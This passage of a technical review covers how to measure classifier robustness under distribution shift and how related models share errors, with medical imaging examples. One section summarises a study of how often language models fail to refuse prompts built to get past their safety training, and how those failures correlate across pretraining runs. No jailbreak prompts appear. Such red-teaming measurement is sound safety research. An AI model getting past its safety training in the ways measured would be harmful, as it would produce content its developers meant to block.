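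Dividing the OOD score by the ID score has the same weakness. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight image models on tissue slides and included such a ratio in an overall reliability index, but warned that the ratio partly rewards models with weak ID performance.

### Effective robustness with one ID test

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy is above or below the level predicted from its ID accuracy. The prediction is based on a set of baseline models, which in this study were 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet.

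Accuracy can't go above 1, so a straight line through raw accuracies could predict impossible values. The usual solution is to rescale them with the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The researchers then fit a line to the baseline models,

logit(OOD) = *w* · logit(ID) + *b*,

and subtract its prediction from the OOD accuracy of the model they want to judge:

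effective robustness = OOD − expit(*w* · logit(ID) + *b*),

where expit(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns a logit back into an accuracy.

Suppose the fit gives *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.6. A model with an ID accuracy of 0.80 has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.786, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.687. If the model's observed OOD accuracy is 0.72, its effective robustness is 0.72 − 0.687 = +0.033.

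The next table applies the same line to three invented models.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | +0.033 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.042 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | −0.022 |

From best to worst, the order is C, B, A by OOD accuracy; C, A, B by drop; and A, C, B by effective robustness.

Model C has negative effective robustness despite having the smallest drop in accuracy, because its odds of a correct answer fall by more than the line predicts. When *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.6, the line predicts that the shift cuts a model's odds by 45%, because *e*<sup>−0.6</sup> is about 0.55. Model C's odds fall from 19 to about 8, a cut of 57%, while model A's fall from 4 to about 2.6, a cut of 36%.

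A model can have high effective robustness and still have lower OOD accuracy than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a test that scores a classifier on its worst result across several nearly identical video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers call the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention produces its relative robustness, and they recommend that an intervention improve both effective and relative robustness.

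### Why models fall on a line

Effective robustness only makes sense if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. They measured the fit by *R*², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. *R*² was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

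Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which the line follows from the mathematics. The two classes are round clouds of points in many dimensions, centred on *μ* and −*μ*, with spread *σ*. The distribution shift multiplies *μ* by *α*, moves it a distance *β* in a random direction *Δ*, and multiplies the spread by *γ*. For a linear classifier with weights *θ*, the accuracies are then related by

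Φ<sup>−1</sup>(OOD) = (*α*/*γ*) · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ID) + (*β*/(*γσ*)) · *θ*ᵀ*Δ*/‖*θ*‖,

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit, a rescaling much like the logit. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given *θ*, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls on the same line.

This holds only if the classifier's weights are independent of *Δ*. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data can contain information about the shift, in which case the pretrained models may lie above the line. In a medical study, *Δ* could be the look of images from hospital B's scanner. A checkpoint pretrained on images from that scanner could give every classifier fine-tuned from it the same advantage.

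Real pretrained models only sometimes follow the same line as models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on that line, though further up it, in the CIFAR-10 and satellite tests, but they followed a different line for photographs of wildlife from unfamiliar camera locations. One possible reason is that ImageNet's photographs show objects from many angles, which may help with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

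### How the choice of ID test can decide the winner

When models have different training data, it isn't clear which test counts as in-distribution (ID). *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test was ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. A line was fitted to each group's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. When ImageNet was the ID test, the YFCC models' line was generally higher, so training on YFCC seemed to give more robustness. When the ID test came from YFCC, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

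A model usually does worse on an ID test that doesn't match its training data. This low ID accuracy lowers its predicted OOD accuracy, which is then easy to exceed.

Suppose a classifier trained at hospital A has an accuracy of 0.90 there and 0.80 at hospital B, while one trained at hospital B has an accuracy of 0.80 at A and 0.90 at B. Both have an accuracy of 0.80 at hospital C. If the ID test comes from hospital A, the line with *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.6 predicts an accuracy at hospital C of 0.832 for the classifier from A and 0.687 for the one from B. Their effective robustness is then −0.032 and +0.113. If the ID test comes from hospital B, the two figures swap, although neither classifier has changed.

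### Using two ID tests

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once:

logit(OOD) = *w*<sub>1</sub> · logit(ID<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub> · logit(ID<sub>2</sub>) + *b*.

Effective robustness is still the observed OOD accuracy minus the prediction, but the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. In the hospital example, with *w*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and *b* = −0.4, the plane predicts 0.80 for both classifiers, and neither has an advantage.

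Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two ID accuracies. Shi and colleagues produced these models by training on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. YFCC has captions but no class labels, so they built its ID test set by matching the photographs' tags with ImageNet's class names. They kept 50 images for each of 451 classes.

The table gives the average effective robustness of several groups of models, in percentage points. LAION is a collection of captioned images from the web, and the YFCC and LAION models are all versions of CLIP. The single ID test was CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and ImageNet in the others.

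| Models | OOD test | One ID test | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| YFCC | Average of four ImageNet variants | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| LAION | Average of four ImageNet variants | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | Average of four ImageNet variants | +22.59 | +1.30 |

Earlier studies credited CLIP with exceptional effective robustness, but nearly all of this apparent advantage disappears with a second in-distribution (ID) test. Shi and colleagues concluded that CLIP generally has no effective robustness when the calculation includes both ID accuracies.

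Part of the better fit is automatic, since an extra predictor can't make a least-squares fit worse for the models used to fit it. The last row is the most convincing because its models weren't used in the fitting. The average size of their prediction error fell from 22.59 to 2.63 points. The average effective robustness is small, but it includes an advantage of 7.49 points on one of the four tests, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

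The method helped much less with fine-tuned models, which are the usual kind in medicine. When Shi and colleagues pretrained CLIP models on LAION and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, using the second ID test reduced the average error only from 3.57 to 3.27 points. On sketches, the error rose from 4.78 to 7.50. It is hard to say how much a fine-tuned model's behaviour should still reflect its pretraining data, and the plane cannot represent this.

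Training on LAION can help a model classify drawings and sketches even if its effective robustness is near zero. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that web collections contain many such images, and an ID test taken from LAION probably contains some too. Controlling for accuracy on that test would then remove part of the benefit of training on them from the measured robustness. This adjustment is right for testing whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond what its data provide, but it would hide a real advantage from someone choosing a model to label sketches.

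### What the two-test method assumes

The calculation requires an ID test for each training dataset, so it can't be done for models whose pretraining data is private. The two ID tests also need to resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test, and ID and OOD performance have to be linearly related among models trained on the same data. The OOD test also has to be new to every model.

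Two chest X-ray collections from different hospitals could easily fail the second requirement. If the hospitals differ from each other as much as they differ from hospital C, each "ID" test is an OOD test for half the models.

The number of models needed grows quickly with the number of training datasets. Each comparison by Shi and colleagues involved only two training datasets, but used between 103 and 148 models. In the chest X-ray benchmark, using an ID test for each of the DenseNet's seven training datasets would mean fitting eight coefficients to only ten models. A plane with that many coefficients would closely fit almost any set of scores, so every model's effective robustness would be near zero, whether or not the model was robust.

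Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, faced this problem when comparing more than 650 classifiers trained on a wide range of datasets. They abandoned fitted lines and used average accuracy over several OOD tests as their main measure. The average is easy to interpret but, as they note, can hide large differences between shifts. They also trained over 25 models themselves on controlled combinations of data, which controls for differences in training data directly instead of adjusting for them afterwards.

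If all the models have the same training data, one ID test is enough, and adding another can change the ranking for no clear benefit. Shi and colleagues ranked their LAION models on ImageNet-V2 twice, first using only the LAION test and then using both ID tests, and the order partly reversed (a rank correlation of −0.49).

### Baseline models from the same few checkpoints

A fitted line is an estimate, and it appears more precise when there are more baseline models. Taori and colleagues drew a confidence band around theirs using the bootstrap, which refits the line to many random resamples of the data. If each resample draws models one by one, the method assumes they are independent, and the band can be far too narrow when models are related.

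Suppose a group fine-tunes 60 baseline classifiers, 20 from each of three checkpoints. On the logit scale, the checkpoints differ in how far their descendants tend to lie from the true line, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Classifiers from the same checkpoint vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a model with about average ID accuracy, the standard error of the line's height is

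√(0.2²/3 + 0.1²/60) ≈ 0.116.

Someone who treats the 60 classifiers as independent would instead calculate

√((0.2² + 0.1²)/60) ≈ 0.029,

which is four times too small. Near a predicted accuracy of 0.687, these correspond to standard errors of 0.025 and 0.006. The effective robustness of +0.033 in the worked example is more than five of the small standard errors but only 1.3 of the correct ones. Even with a perfectly known line, a classifier from a new checkpoint would typically miss it by about 0.04 in accuracy, so +0.033 would be nothing unusual.

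Classifiers from one checkpoint, saved at different points in training, may fit a line with a high *R*². That would only show that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for relatives of that checkpoint, and another checkpoint's relatives could lie on a different line. It is better to use one or two classifiers from each of many checkpoints than many classifiers from a few.

### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

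Every method so far requires labels for the OOD test, which in medicine means paying experts to read images from the new hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate OOD accuracy without those labels, using agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, whether or not it is right.

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of models, calculate the agreement on the ID test and on the unlabelled OOD images.
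2. Rescale the agreements with the probit and fit a line that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.
3. Apply the same line to each model's ID accuracy to get an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

For example, suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. An ID accuracy of 0.90 has a probit of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.73, which corresponds to an estimated OOD accuracy of 0.77.

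The third step works because, for neural networks, the agreement line is nearly the same as the accuracy line. On the satellite images, the slopes were 0.954 and 0.952. The match is surprising because two models can agree on a wrong answer, and Baek and colleagues don't have a full explanation for it. They also developed a more precise version, ALine-D, which uses each model's own OOD agreement with the others and needs at least three models. Its average error was 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2.

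In the experiments, the accuracies followed a line closely whenever the agreements did, and were scattered when the agreements were. A group can therefore use agreement to check whether ID accuracy is a good guide to OOD accuracy before labelling any OOD images.

### Why the method can fail for models from one checkpoint

Most of the networks in these experiments were trained from scratch, independently of one another. Medical classifiers are more often lightly fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method still works for models fine-tuned this way. They fine-tuned one pretrained model many times, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting values of the new last layer, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data each run used.

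The table gives the error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. CIFAR10C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The last column is for language models that were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and then answered questions about Amazon reviews.

| What differed between runs | CIFAR10C, linear probing | CIFAR10C, full fine-tuning | Amazon questions, full fine-tuning |
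|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the last layer | 14.64% | 29.37% | 6.34% |
| Order of the training data | 37.01% | 69.98% | 10.30% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.85% | 33.57% | 16.21% |

Random last layers gave the smallest error in every column, and Saxena and colleagues found that, of the three sources, only they reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The advantage is large for linear probing but small for full fine-tuning with random subsets. The error can still be large, though. If the true accuracy is 0.70, an error of 14.64% is about ten points, as large as many of the gaps that robustness studies try to measure. However, some of the corruptions had weak agreement lines, and when Saxena and colleagues left these out of a later comparison, the error on CIFAR10C was 5.44%.

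The method works only if agreement between models falls in step with accuracy on the OOD test. Runs that differed only in data order or subset agreed almost as often on OOD images as on ID ones. This put the agreement line close to the diagonal, so the method predicted OOD accuracies that were too high, close to the ID accuracies. In a hospital, this error would be dangerous because it would make a failing model look safe.

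A little algebra suggests why shared weights have this effect in linear probing. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> be the last layers of two models with the same frozen encoder. For an image with features *z*, their scores differ by

(*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>)ᵀ*z*.

Training barely changes a last layer in directions where the training images' features hardly vary, for the same reason that directions absent from the training data stayed fixed in Kumar and colleagues' analysis. In those directions, *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub> stays close to its starting value. If the two last layers started out identical, that value is zero, so both models treat an unfamiliar image with large features in those directions nearly the same way. If the layers started from different random values, the models treat such an image differently and disagree more often.

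Saxena and colleagues similarly suggest, but don't prove, that lightly fine-tuned models may revert to their shared pretrained behaviour on OOD data. Their control experiment fits this explanation. When they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for up to 200 epochs, all three sources of randomness worked, presumably because long training from scratch leads the networks to very different weights.

Another option is to combine models from several checkpoints. This worked for classifiers and question-answering systems built from the OPT, GPT and Llama families of language models, which all fell on one line. The estimates for questions about unfamiliar texts were off by 1.6% to 6.3%. This approach may not work as well for medical images, because earlier studies found that image models with different pretraining data can follow different accuracy lines.

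### Camelyon17, where ID accuracy predicts very little

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. In the version Miller and colleagues used, the OOD test set comes from a hospital that is absent from the training data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue.

Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it. Starting from ImageNet weights didn't strengthen the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Heavily augmenting the training images narrowed the spread but didn't remove it.

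Baek and colleagues measured an *R*² of only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The low agreement *R*² correctly showed, without any labels, that there was no useful line. ALine-D's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, still better than the four other methods they tested (6.8 to 13.6 points). When Saxena and colleagues repeated the test with linear probes on CLIP, the agreement *R*² was 0.59, well short of the 0.95 they required before trusting an estimate.

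One of several possible explanations for the missing linear trend is that patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of them can amount to a fairly small test set. Miller and colleagues simulated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, and OOD accuracy became more variable.

Another explanation is that the models learn to recognise the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology models and found that every model's features strongly reflected the medical centre a slide came from. When classifiers built on these features got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another type from the same centre. A model can rely on such features without losing ID accuracy, and then fail at a new hospital by an amount that can't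 be inferred from its ID accuracy.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

Effective robustness loses its meaning when models don't fall close to a line. A model far above a fitted line with an *R*² of 0.26 isn't exceptional, because most models are far from that line. It is more sensible to report OOD accuracy directly, at as many hospitals as possible. Koyun's benchmark does this by training on each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and testing on each of the others, for 20 transfers with each of the eight models.

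The drop can also be misleading when the ID test data aren't independent of the training data. Koyun divided the patches from each hospital at random, so patches from one slide can be in both the training set and the ID test set. This makes the ID scores too high, as Koyun acknowledges. Any drop calculated from them is therefore too large. The OOD scores don't have this problem, because the training and test slides come from different hospitals.

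### Recent tests on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly reported models' scores and how much those scores drop under distribution shift. In *From Adults to Children* (October 2026), Inácio, Proença and Neves fine-tuned eight pretrained models on X-rays of adults from VinDr-CXR and tested them on X-rays of children. The best AUCs, averaged over five labels, were about 0.92 for adults and 0.78 for children, and every model's AUC was more than 0.10 lower for children. A model with a high AUC for adults didn't necessarily have a small drop. The researchers report the children's AUC and the drop separately, because a model can have a small drop and still do badly on children.

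Some of the drop probably comes from differences in labelling. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and a finding counted as present if any of them reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. This affects all eight models, so it matters more for the size of the drop than for how the models compare.

The size of a performance drop also depends on the metric. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models trained on PadChest lost 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC when tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, but more than 0.5 in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The study attributes such differences to worse calibration and worse retrieval of positive cases. Prevalence may also contribute. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 at any hospital but an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the finding, so AUPRC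 can fall at a new hospital just because the finding is rarer there.

Effective robustness calculated from AUCs can be misleading at low ID scores. The line from the worked example would predict an OOD AUC of 0.35 for a model that guesses on the ID test, but the correct value is 0.5. The line should be used only within the range of the baseline models' ID scores.

Inácio and colleagues adapted each of the eight models in three ways: linear probing, fine-tuning the last block, and full fine-tuning. These 24 results may be enough points for such a line, but they come from only eight sets of pretrained weights. All the models were fine-tuned on the same adults' radiographs, so VinDr-CXR is a fair ID test for that stage, but some had been pretrained on radiographs and others on everyday photographs. A model might therefore be above the line because of its pretraining data, and its three versions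 would probably all be above it.

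## How similarly related models fail

Three versions of one pretrained model can have similar scores at a new hospital because they get the same patients wrong, or because they get different patients wrong equally often. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases. If the versions fail on the same patients, testing all three adds little to testing one, and a hospital that uses one version to check another will miss the errors they share.

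### Measuring shared errors

Give each test case a 1 if a model gets it wrong and a 0 if it gets it right. The error correlation of two models, φ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their two columns of ones and zeros. If the models get shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the cases wrong, and both are wrong on a share *p*<sub>12</sub>, then

φ = (*p*<sub>12</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

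The value of φ is 0 if the two models' errors are independent, because the share of cases both get wrong is then *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases.

Agreement between two models is useful for estimating OOD accuracy without labels, but it is a poor measure of shared errors. Suppose two pneumonia classifiers are each right about 95% of 2,000 patients, and their errors are independent:

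| | Classifier B right | Classifier B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier A right** | 1,805 | 95 |
| **Classifier A wrong** | 95 | 5 |

The two classifiers agree on 1,810 of the 2,000 patients, or 90.5%, even though their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0). Almost all of that agreement comes from patients they both classify correctly. If 60 of each classifier's 100 errors were shared, joint failures would rise twelvefold and φ would be 0.58, but agreement would rise only to 96%. Two worse classifiers, each correct on 80% of the patients, would also agree on 90.5% if they shared 305 of their 400 errors each, with a φ of 0.70.

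φ has a weakness of its own when one model is much better than the other. If one gets 5% of cases wrong and the other 20%, φ can't exceed 0.46, even if every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one. It is therefore worth reporting *p*<sub>12</sub> as well.

φ and the joint failure rate can also lead to different conclusions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of language models that judged whether statements were true. When they read the judgments from the models' internal activity, φ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted a false statement almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), and with a second way of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Joint failure depends on each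 model's error rate as well as on φ, and a less similar model may also be less accurate.

For tasks with more than two possible answers, researchers often measure how frequently two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This shows whether the models make the same mistake, but not whether they fail on the same cases. The measure is useless for a yes-or-no finding such as pneumonia, because two wrong answers about the same case always match.

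Unrelated models usually have a positive φ too, because some cases are hard for any model. Wrong labels also raise φ, since two models that are both right will both appear to fail. If 20 of the 2,000 labels in the example were wrong, the apparent joint failures would rise from 5 to about 23, and φ from 0 to 0.14. Measuring the effect of shared weights therefore requires comparing pairs of models that share them with pairs that don't, on the same cases.

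All of these measures concern individual cases. Li and colleagues define a separate correlation for models' average performance. The distinction matters because what models share can have one effect on how often they fail and a different effect on which cases they fail on.

### One dataset, several pretraining runs

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how shared training affects the way models fail. The study used 25 "data recipes", each a collection of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing, and three language models from separate pretraining runs on each recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues made two versions of each of these 75 models, using the same safety training but changing the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model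 to each of 3,212 prompts meant to get past its safety training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would have slightly different failure rates. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation *r* between two models' failure rates by the reliability of the measurements:

*r*<sub>corrected</sub> = *r* / √(*ρ*<sub>*a*</sub>*ρ*<sub>*b*</sub>).

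Here the reliability *ρ*<sub>*a*</sub> is the expected correlation between model *a*'s failure rates and those from a new set of 20 responses by the same model. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.90 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.947.

The next table gives the average corrected correlations. Its last column shows, for prompts on which one model failed at least 90% of the time, the share on which the other model did too.

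| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The drop from a new pretraining run appeared in all 25 recipes, and in models with 150 million and 300 million weights as well as in the main set with a billion.

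Much of the 0.811 correlation between separate runs comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate this common difficulty and subtract it. The gap between models from one run and models from separate runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

They also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were identical. Only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in the computer's arithmetic could differ. Models built on different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 within a single run, all for the same data recipe. Reusing a seed is therefore almost like using a new one, so a lineage table should identify the weights file and not just the recipe and seed.

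The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but the recipe clearly matters more for the average than for individual prompts. The two results are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on a model's average failure rate. A change of data could make a model fail ten percentage points more often on every prompt without changing its correlation with other models.

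The pretraining run still affects averages. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the order was the reverse of the order based on all six models per recipe. A single model's average had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. With three pretraining runs, the standard error fell to 1.99 points.

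Chang and colleagues could identify a model's ancestor from its pattern of failures. Given one model from each of the 75 runs, they matched every remaining model to the right run, and they still did so 98% of the time with just 50 randomly chosen prompts. This method might help fill in a lineage table when a developer keeps the weights secret. But the matched models had been through the same safety training in a different order, and the method may not work after a different kind of fine-tuning.

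These results come from fairly small language models, all from one family of pretraining runs. Some of the recipes may differ only in how their text was filtered, so the small effect of changing the data is weak evidence about the effect of switching from photographs to chest X-rays. The model that judged the responses also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average failure rate from 0.528 to 0.278. The gap remained when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, but the estimate was imprecise (0.156, 95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

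How much the pretraining run matters also seems to depend on the task. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on sets of BERT models like the MultiBERTs, in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected ordinary task predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did.

### Shared errors between models with no known relation

In most comparisons, nobody controlled which pretrained weights, training data or software the models shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 language models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Picking wrong answers at random would have given about 13% and 33%.

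In a regression on pairs of models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. These associations may not be causal. Open models with the same architecture often descend from the same weights, so the second figure may partly reflect shared weights.

On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed with others on wrong answers about 5.5 points more often, compared with 2.2 points for models from the same company. This could be because good models are becoming more alike, or because the few questions they get wrong tend to have a single tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same error.

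Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answers far more often than any public information about them would explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between the two. By comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97%. Agreement this close is a good reason to ask the developers about a model's origins, but it doesn't show what the models share.

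Lower correlations are even weaker evidence of shared ancestry. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors on individual questions correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more correlated than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which have different developers. The way error is measured probably accounts for some of that correlation. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), three forecasters who always answer close to 50% will all be off by about half in the same direction on each question, whatever their ancestry.

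### Medical classifiers that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten retinal classifiers from the same ImageNet weights. The classifiers' scores varied more on an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Two of the classifiers also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

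D'Amour and colleagues also compared ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Overall accuracy was similar, but accuracy on some skin types varied more. For type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, one of the darker types, randomly regrouping the images produced that much variation only 3% of the time. For three other types, the variation was consistent with chance. One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

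These experiments show that related models with equal in-distribution scores can perform differently under distribution shift, but they don't show whether the models fail on the same patients. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to answering that question by measuring how often two models disagreed on everyday photographs from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The last column shows the disagreement divided by the error rate.

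| Models | Test | Error rate | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s, each trained from scratch | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| 50 ResNet-50s, each trained from scratch | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| 30 BiT networks, fine-tuned from one checkpoint | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| 30 BiT networks, fine-tuned from one checkpoint | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

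Disagreement tripled or quadrupled under the shift, but errors rose almost as much. So most of the extra disagreement came from the models making more errors, and their errors became only slightly less alike. The BiT networks disagreed less for a given number of errors on both tests, as expected from shared weights. They are also larger and were pretrained on more data, so the shared weights may not be the only reason.

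*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 50 medical image classifiers for each of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. The datasets covered CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and X-rays. Within each combination, the 50 classifiers started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 classifiers had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best in their group.

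The 50 classifiers gave less uniform answers for individual patients. The share of images on which they didn't all agree ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, with one architecture) to 50% (breast ultrasound, with another). An image counts even if only one classifier differs from the other 49, so two classifiers picked at random would disagree much less often. All 50 also got some of the same images wrong, and comparing the classifiers would not reveal those errors.

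### Shared encoders in medical segmentation

The closest medical counterpart to the language-model experiment is *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). Choi, Kim and colleagues froze 11 public image encoders and trained a small output layer on each one four times with different seeds. They tested the resulting models on five outlining tasks across four collections of medical images and gave every image a Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert outline. The table shows how strongly two models' Dice scores correlated across images.

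| Task | Same encoder or release | Different encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.940 | 0.675 |
| Left ventricle of the heart (MRI) | 0.955 | 0.638 |
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 0.927 | 0.587 |
| Optic cup | 0.867 | 0.310 |
| Optic disc | 0.870 | 0.230 |

About a fifth of the pairs in the middle column combine the small and medium versions of the DINOv2 encoder, which were released together but have separate weights. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the collection to 17 encoders and counted only pairs with identical encoder weights, the correlations ranged from 0.959 to 0.989.

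Sharing an encoder made the most difference on the two tasks involving the optic cup and disc, which are structures at the back of the eye. These were also the only tasks in which the training and test images came from different collections, so related models may rely more on their shared features when the data are unfamiliar. But both tasks use the same 95 test photographs, and something else about them could be responsible.

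Related models can be expected to fail alike when their encoders are frozen and only a tiny layer is trained, so the researchers also fine-tuned all the weights. On the optic cup, the correlation between models from the same encoder or release hardly changed (0.871), while the correlation between models from different encoders rose from 0.310 to 0.657. The gap narrowed because unrelated models became more alike. Fine-tuning every encoder on the same images with the same recipe probably gave them new failures in common. The narrower gap alone could be mistaken for evidence that fine-tuning makes models more independent.

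Besides shared weights, similar architecture probably contributes to shared failures. Among the 17 encoders, different checkpoints from one family, such as two sizes of ResNet, correlated at 0.400 to 0.745 depending on the task, compared with 0.194 to 0.650 for encoders from different families. When Choi and colleagues trained two kinds of network from random weights, pairs of the same kind were more alike than mixed pairs, by 0.133 on the heart images and 0.317 on the optic cup. They say their comparisons can't separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and checkpoint.

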